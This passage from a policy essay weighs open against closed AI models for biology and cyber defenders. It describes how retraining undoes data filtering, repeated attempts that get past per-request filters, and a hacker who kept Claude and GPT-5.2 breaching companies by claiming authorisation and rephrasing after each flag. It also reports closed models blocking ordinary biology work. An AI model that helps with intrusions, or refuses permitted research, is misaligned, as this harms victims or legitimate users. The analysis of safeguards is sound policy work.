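Defenders benefit from the same combination of open specialised models and a closed general one. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in under four weeks, Claude made more than 30 open biological models run about four times as fast on average. An earlier protein-design project had let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. If the speed-up applied in full, $10,000 of that work would cost about $2,500. Claude is closed, but it could improve these models, and Anthropic could publish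 the faster code, because the models' developers had released them openly.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. It was trained on DNA from organisms across the tree of life, and it predicts the next letter in a sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. For example, biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful.

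Researchers can also retrain Evo 2. King and colleagues did so in 2025 with viruses that infect only bacteria, research that might lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. A supplier of a closed model seems unlikely to prepare a special version for every such project. Outsiders can test Evo 2 independently too. *ViroBench* (2026), for example, compared several versions of it with other open models. There are fewer clear examples of Evo 2 helping with pandemic preparedness itself.

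Evo 2's makers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) out of its training data. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design dangerous human viruses. Leaving data out seems more durable than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material.

Other people can add what the makers left out, and Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that such further training partly restored the missing abilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also used Evo 2 as its main test case, because the deliberate gap in the model's training gave the testers a known starting point.

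Righetti and colleagues then looked at whether a coding assistant makes such retraining easier. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the retraining over a weekend in March 2026 with Claude Code, which never refused. Evo 2 got better at predicting the kind of sequence its developers had excluded, but the improvement was not statistically significant on a small set of sequences it had not trained on. Righetti and colleagues think Evo 2 currently poses little danger even after retraining, because other public models already do better on the relevant tasks. They worry that developers will protect much more capable models in the same way.

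In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, published a more controlled test in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins, and compared how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter therefore removed roughly what it was meant to, although most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

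Further training on the missing proteins restored the performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and anyone attempting this needs suitable data and some skill, but the expense would hardly deter a determined person who had both.

The filter also affects defenders. A vaccine developer who wants to anticipate new variants needs good predictions about viral mutations, which the filtered models are worse at making. The developer can retrain the model too, so the safeguard mostly stops people who lack the skill or don't bother to retrain it, whatever their intentions, and it will stop fewer of them as coding assistants improve.

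### Closed models for vetted biologists

Biologists without special access have had a harder time with the strongest closed models than most security teams have. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a weaker model. It didn't tell users it was doing this until complaints forced it to, according to an earlier issue of *Five Things* (2026). The same issue says Fable would not even recognise the biologist Stephen Turner as a person.

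On 7 August Anthropic released a new filter that cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. It mostly benefits students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Fable still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic explains that it still diverts these requests because scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

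The filter that blocked Hugging Face could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. But better filters alone won't help a virologist who uses the public Fable, because Anthropic has decided to block the whole subject for people it has not vetted.

Vetted biologists can do much more, because Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives them access to its models with looser safeguards. The program has included Mythos 5.2 since November. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, and that the public Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the safeguards block this work, they therefore limit a protein designer without vetted access more than any lack of ability in the public models does.

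OpenAI has several access routes of its own. Its biodefence programme sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for approved projects, and a separate programme lets vetted organisations use its general models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for the general models. An applicant must have controls against misuse by its staff, name a person responsible for those controls, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must usually cover third-party claims if somebody uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can end access whenever it thinks this is necessary.

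A national laboratory probably meets these conditions, but a university group with four people and no legal department may struggle to. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and the program accepts only selected institutions with service agreements. Neither company has published how many biologists it refused or how long the approved ones waited.

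Access has also depended on location. Tarre's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was at first offering the model only to customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide could apply from 11 September, almost five months later, with charges starting in October. The biodefence programme, however, accepts qualified applicants from anywhere.

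This is evidence of exclusion by country, but it doesn't show that laboratories in poorer countries in particular are excluded. The paperwork, the liability terms, the price and a preference for well-known institutions would plausibly disadvantage them most, but nobody seems to have counted how many applied or were turned away.

### Controlling the data and the DNA

Righetti and colleagues want developers of powerful biological models to check who their users are, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In July, RAND published a detailed study of controlled access to biological models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest a less strict approach, in which developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Those users could still retrain the model, but any of them could also leak it.

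Restricting a single model would achieve little if somebody else could quickly build an equivalent. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model about as accurate as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, in four months. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training the earlier AlphaFold 2 would cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. Collecting the protein structures it was trained on took decades and cost about $12 billion. In Commey's model, $\lambda$ is the rate at which an actor finds substitutes. For a capable actor, $\lambda$ is high for a model of this kind and low for the data used to train it.

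Controls on new and especially dangerous datasets therefore look more promising than controls on every model. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have asked for tighter rules on such data. One proposal would sort datasets into levels and limit only the most worrying ones to approved users. This would not restrict data that is already public, and slow approvals could delay vaccine research.

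Righetti and colleagues also want governments to require DNA screening, in which companies that make custom DNA check what their customers order. Screening works whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or none. They want it to be mandatory because an attacker could otherwise look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

### Which needs carry over from cybersecurity

The need for customisation is the argument for open models that applies best to biology. Biologists retrain specialised models for particular organisms and problems, and some have a further reason to retrain a model if it has been filtered. These are arguments for keeping specialised models like Evo 2 open, at least while better ones are already public. They are much weaker arguments for publishing a general model as capable as Fable 5. Such a model could guide an amateur through unfamiliar work, while the vaccine developers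 and government laboratories on OpenAI's list can use a closed one.

Cost matters less for those organisations, because OpenAI sponsors some of their work and because laboratory tests and trials are expensive whatever model they use. Academic laboratories can get discounted plans and up to $50,000 in credits per project from Anthropic. But in August Anthropic limited biologists on these plans to its Opus models (*Expanding support for scientists*), so the discount did not cover its strongest model. A free specialised model may be the only realistic choice for a poorly funded group, and Anthropic's faster code makes it cheaper to run.

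Privacy could matter as much in biology as in cybersecurity. Hospitals hold patients' genetic data, companies have secret drug candidates, and government laboratories do classified work. Anthropic describes an exemption from 30-day data retention for existing Mythos customers, but it covers only the company's cybersecurity programme. Still, there is no recorded case so far of a defender in biology having to turn to an open model in an emergency, as Hugging Face did in cybersecurity. Lawrence Livermore, which does highly sensitive work, was willing to collaborate with a supplier of closed models on at least part of it.

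The sovereignty argument is strongest for public health laboratories outside the United States. An order like the one in June could cut them off from an American model during an outbreak. A two-week interruption would matter little for designing a vaccine, which takes months, but if cases double weekly, recognising an outbreak two weeks late means four times as many cases. A saved open model would protect them against that delay, provided it is good at the task and somebody has tested it beforehand. Countries without a factory that could make the vaccines would still depend on other countries for them.

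## Ways to meet defenders' needs without publishing weights

A public health laboratory that fears losing its model during an outbreak needs a copy that nobody else can switch off, and a bank that isn't allowed to let its source code leave its premises needs a copy it can run there. Publishing the weights would help both, but neither needs everyone else to have a copy, so an arrangement that gives control to the defender alone might also work. By the end of 2026, suppliers were selling several such arrangements.

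### Closed models on a customer's own premises

Claude first became available inside customers' own data centres on 2 December, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, installs and runs the chips, storage and networking, while the customer supplies space and power. Prompts and answers stay on site. A customer can also share the installation with organisations it trusts, so a government could run one system for all its agencies.

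OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Installation normally takes three to six months after the customer prepares a suitable data centre, and the choice of models varies by country. The system stays connected to an ordinary AWS cloud region for management, but the customer's data doesn't have to travel over that link.

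Google sells a system that runs Gemini, its family of models, with no outside connection. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes this disconnected system, which runs on hardware Google supplies, and a connected one, in which Google manages the software on the customer's own machines. In April, Google brought its latest Flash models to connected customers; disconnected customers could already run Gemini. Flash models are built for speed and low cost, so they are not Google's strongest. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists Singapore's GovTech agency and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users.

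Buyers should check what a supplier means by "on-premises". In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would bring Codex, its programming agent, to on-premises environments with the computer maker Dell. It described connecting Codex to data that companies store on Dell systems, but did not say it would install the model there. A bank using it might therefore still be sending its code elsewhere.

Installing a closed model on the bank's own premises meets its privacy needs about as well as open weights would, but does not reduce refusals. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, plus Fable in a few regions, but not Mythos. Opus and Fable are the models that refused Hugging Face, and their trained refusals stay in place wherever they run. For now, a defender apparently has to choose between keeping its data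 on site and using Mythos, Anthropic's most permissive model.

Protection against a cutoff is also incomplete. One early customer is Akbank, a Turkish bank and the kind of foreign user the June order covered. Because Amazon operates the machines, a similar order could probably force it to switch the model off. A disconnected Google system would be harder to disable remotely, but the customer would still depend on Google for newer models.

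The hardware may cost no more than the hardware for a strong open model. Each Nvidia server in Google's system holds eight accelerator chips, and Saxe says GLM-5.2 also runs on eight older ones. But a defender can compress an open model to fit a cheaper machine, or rent the chips for a night. A clinic with an intruder in its network has no data centre for Amazon to use and can't wait three months.

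Some American agencies use open weights for this kind of isolated work. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that the software company Palantir sells them a system built on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, whereas a customer who installs Claude can use the model but doesn't own it.

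### Contracts under which the supplier keeps no data

Many defenders would be happy to send their data to a supplier under a zero-retention contract, which means the supplier stores neither their requests nor its answers. These contracts need no new hardware. But on 9 June Anthropic stopped honouring them for Mythos-class models, which include Fable, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days.

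Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hope that one gets through. If each version succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a filter ($p$) and someone makes 300 independent attempts ($N$), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. A filter that checks each request separately can't detect that someone is trying the same thing 300 times. Anthropic says its staff can read a stored conversation only if its systems flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing, and that the software reviewers use prevents copying.

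In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, particularly if competitors didn't follow. By then, OpenAI was previewing a safety system for eligible business customers that did not require it to keep their data. In September, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) described large companies limiting their own use of the strongest models.

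As a compromise, Anthropic offers a system that monitors records kept in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says the company worked on the design with more than 100 customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that a public beta began on 24 November.

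In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so it was evidently willing to go without the records for a few months when it knew who the customer was.

Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected before the launch that moving a compulsory copy of the data is different from abolishing it. The difference matters in a case like Hugging Face's, where the intruder had collected cloud credentials. If the company's own cloud had held a month of the security team's prompts, the person or model they were investigating might have been able to reach them.

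Even under a true zero-retention contract, the customer can't verify that the supplier deleted the data. It also leaves the building, which the bank's rules forbid.

### Processing that the host cannot read

Special hardware can replace part of that trust. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the contents of its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Before sending any data, the customer's computer requests a signed statement from the chip identifying exactly what software it has loaded. If the signature and the software are as expected, the computer and the chip set up a shared key, and the customer sends encrypted data that only the protected part of the machine can decrypt. An administrator who inspects the memory sees only encrypted data. This slows the model down only moderately, because the chip works on unencrypted data internally.

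A stronger method, homomorphic encryption, keeps the data encrypted while the server processes it. It uses an encryption function $E$ that lets the server compute $E(a+b)$ or $E(ab)$ from $E(a)$ and $E(b)$ without learning $a$ or $b$. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle a supplier could run one on text it cannot read. But a large model performs billions of these operations for each word, and each takes vastly more computation in encrypted form, so the method is too slow for reading 17,000 log entries during an emergency.

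Amazon's closest product is "Zero Operator Access". Amazon promises that neither its own staff nor Anthropic and other model developers can see customers' data while the model is processing it. Hardware that Amazon designed enforces this, so customers still have to trust the design, but that is much better than trusting every employee with a password.

But sealed processing makes misuse harder to police, because a supplier that can't read requests can't look for patterns in them. The supplier could run its filter inside the sealed machine and receive only an alarm, but an investigator's logs full of attack code would set off that alarm, and the supplier couldn't read the logs to see that it was false. A cautious supplier might then make the filter stricter, so defenders who chose sealed processing for privacy would have more of their requests refused.

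### Weights for selected organisations

A developer could also give its weights to a limited group, for example twenty national response teams, under a licence that forbids sharing them. Each team could then run the model offline, retrain it on its own records and, if the licence allowed, train away its refusals. The teams would get nearly everything that publication offers, without the developer handing the model to criminals. Özcan and colleagues suggested something similar for biological models. No leading American developer appears to offer its strongest model this way. Z.ai's partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3, but this only delayed publication.

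The main problem with licensing weights to selected defenders is leaks. Meta gave its first LLaMA model, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. The risk grows with the number of licensees. If each had a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year (a made-up figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten licensees and 63% with a hundred, and a leak would be almost certain with a thousand. In practice the chance would differ between licensees, since a military laboratory is presumably better at guarding a file than a small company. A hidden mark in each copy might identify who leaked it, but wouldn't stop the leaked copy from spreading.

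Licensing therefore suits only a few well-guarded organisations, most of which can already get vetted access. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, which supports giving selected defenders better tools, acknowledges that many of them lack the resources or expertise to use AI for defence. A water utility in that position couldn't run the model or protect its weights. A private installation that the supplier operates requires less of the customer and doesn't give it weights it can copy, which may be why suppliers sell these installations instead.

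### Free use for maintainers and small organisations

Low cost is the easiest need for a closed supplier to meet, because it can charge less. OpenAI and Anthropic already subsidise defenders through their vetted-access programmes. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) also offered GPT-6 Cyber to eligible AWS customers, with credits for some of them.

A volunteer who scans fifty programs a month needs $51,000 of tokens a year, at the $85 per scan that AISI's prices imply for Opus 4.6. The $35 million in credits that Anthropic set aside for open-source security would cover almost 700 such volunteers for a year if spent only on tokens. The credits would probably cost Anthropic less than $35 million, because they are valued at list price.

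But credits don't relieve the shortage of people to check and repair what the scans find. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also identifies this shortage as the current limit. Small organisations face it too. In *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, a ChinaTalk interview, Joshua Saxe contrasts financial firms that employ hundreds of security staff with regional hospital networks where the whole team may be one IT worker and a colleague who has learned some security. Free Mythos credits or free weights would help such a hospital network little. Funding a service with people on call would help more, whichever model those people used.

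A subsidy also lasts only as long as the supplier wants to provide it. A maintainer who uses free credits for routine work may have to stop that work when the credits run out, whereas one who runs a downloaded model pays only for computing.

### Saxe's case for wide access under supervision

In most of these arrangements, a supplier chooses whom to help. Saxe wants suppliers to be much less selective. He was a contractor for American military and intelligence agencies, then founded the team at Meta that measures how well models can hack, and has since co-founded the company Abundant Security. He may therefore profit if defenders adopt AI faster, though his argument doesn't depend on whether he does.

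In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw, so the outcome depends on who adopts it faster. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software and can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so they gain less from AI and have less reason to adopt it quickly. Attackers also tend to avoid closed models, where a supplier's staff can watch and block them. Saxe concludes that suppliers should make their strongest cybersecurity capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response.

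In the ChinaTalk interview, he applies this to the American government's delays of Mythos and GPT-5.6, which he thinks were a mistake. Defenders had been fixing tens of thousands of vulnerabilities with AI, while attackers mostly deceived people or used flaws that were already known. This is decent evidence about the models people had at the time, but weaker evidence of what attackers would do with unrestricted access to stronger models, because few attackers had that access.

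The claim that monitoring keeps attackers away is doubtful. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case, uncovered by the security firm OALABS, in which a hacker in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He had little skill and kept his CV, with his full name, on the server he attacked from. His prompts were often vague, and Claude worked out the remaining steps, including finding weak points, writing exploits and collecting data. He told the models that he was carrying out an authorised test.

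In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, the hacker rephrased the request and carried on. That is roughly one flag per hundred sessions, but if each flag had prompted a person to review the account, someone might have stopped him after a tenth of the work. Detection was poor, and "rapid response" seems to have been missing altogether. Such reviews would be expensive, because honest penetration testers send the same requests and would trigger them too.

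In June Saxe wrote that the priority should be helping defenders adopt AI quickly, even if attackers sometimes reach closed frontier models as well. The supplier would at least have a record of what those attackers did, which helps the police after an attack and helps the supplier recognise the next attacker. The record does little for the 14 companies that were attacked.

Supervision also conflicts with privacy, because it depends on records that zero-retention customers don't want anyone to keep. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves stolen credentials of business customers, and a thief who gets into a zero-retention account won't have their activity recorded either. Saxe's plan is therefore better suited to defenders who scan public code than to those who handle patient records.

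Uren, by contrast, thinks the hacker could now get the same automation from a Qwen model on his own computer. If so, refusing him access to Claude would achieve little, and governments would do better to improve the security of ordinary systems. Like Sacks's argument, Uren's supports wide access only to capabilities that open models already have.

### Why Saxe also wants American open weights

Saxe wants American companies to release more and stronger open-weight models, even though supervised access might seem to make them unnecessary. He is mainly worried about reliance on models under China's indirect control, rather than about defenders who can't get closed models. He asks readers to imagine that such models do 80% of the AI work in liberal democracies and are executing commands on production servers. He concedes that American releases would give extra capability to attackers "in the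 shadows", but considers this a much smaller danger. He also thinks restricting open weights is futile, because it would take more cooperation between the US and China than they have managed on any other issue.

This argument works best for an American model about as good as the strongest Chinese one. It could replace the Chinese model on many servers while giving attackers little they couldn't already download. A model well ahead of the Chinese ones would attract more users but also give attackers new capabilities. Saxe doesn't separate the two cases. He told ChinaTalk that governments might spend $100 million to $1 billion retraining models like Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 into cyberweapons, and a stronger American model would give them a better starting point.

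It is also uncertain how many users would switch. Companies that chose Chinese models because they were cheap would want an American one at a similar price, and a developer that gives away its weights has trouble recovering its training costs.

### Studying safeguards from the inside

Researchers who study safeguards can answer some of their questions with an ordinary subscription to a closed model. For example, AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by repeating its requests, and anyone can try that on a closed model. But an interface that returns only text isn't enough for questions about what happens inside the model.

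A common method is the probe. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher records these lists, $h$, for thousands of harmful and harmless requests and fits a simple detector:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training sets the number $b$ and the list $w$, which determines how much each activation counts. If the detector works on new requests, the model represents something correlated with harm. To test whether the model uses that representation, the researcher shifts the activations in the direction of $w$ and checks whether the model starts to refuse. Both the detector and this test require access to the model's internals.

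Researchers need to be able to retrain a model to study how long its safeguards last. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, could measure how easily further training undoes data filtering because they had built the protein models themselves. OpenAI ran a similar test on its own open-weight GPT-OSS models, training away their refusals and measuring how capable the altered versions were in biology. Outsiders can run such tests on any model they can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open weights with enabling breakthrough research, and AISI relies on open models for some of its work, although both warn that releasing weights cannot be undone.

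Developers could support almost all of these experiments without publishing weights. They could let approved researchers read and change a model's activations, and could retrain copies for them inside the developer's data centre. For the most sensitive work, researchers could use the weights in a secured room. Providing this access would take engineers a good deal of time, and detailed activations might help someone copy the model, so it is realistic for dozens of research groups but probably not for thousands.

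The usual reply is that outsiders would then study only what developers permit, whereas a researcher who has downloaded a model needs no one's permission. A company could turn down a project on how easily its model's safeguards can be removed, or insist on reviewing the paper. It could also retire the model before a second team had checked the result. Even a company acting in good faith could do these things, since a busy company will favour projects it finds useful. Letting a government institute choose the projects would help, but the institute would need legal power to make companies cooperate, and governments have secrets of their own.

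But this kind of independence doesn't require the newest model. Much work on probes and retraining can use GLM-5.2, which nobody can withdraw. The results may not hold for stronger models, so researchers would occasionally want a newer one. Open weights also don't help researchers study some of the most important safeguards. The filters that blocked Hugging Face run alongside Claude on Anthropic's machines, so researchers need Anthropic's cooperation to measure how often the filters stop honest investigators.

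### Which alternative meets which need

The table compares each arrangement with an ordinary subscription to a closed model, assuming the supplier has accepted the defender or researcher. Licensing the weights comes closest to publishing them, but nobody seems to offer this for the strongest models. The supplier can end or decline to renew any of these arrangements, so none fully guarantees continued access.

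| Arrangement | Accepted requests | Privacy | Cost | Customization | Continuity | Independent research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the customer's premises | No | Fully | No | No | Partly | No |
| Zero-retention contract | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Processing the host cannot read | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Weights licensed to selected organisations | Fully, if the licence allows retraining | Fully | Partly | Fully | Partly | Partly |
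| Free or subsidised use | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Wide closed access with monitoring | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deeper access for approved researchers | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
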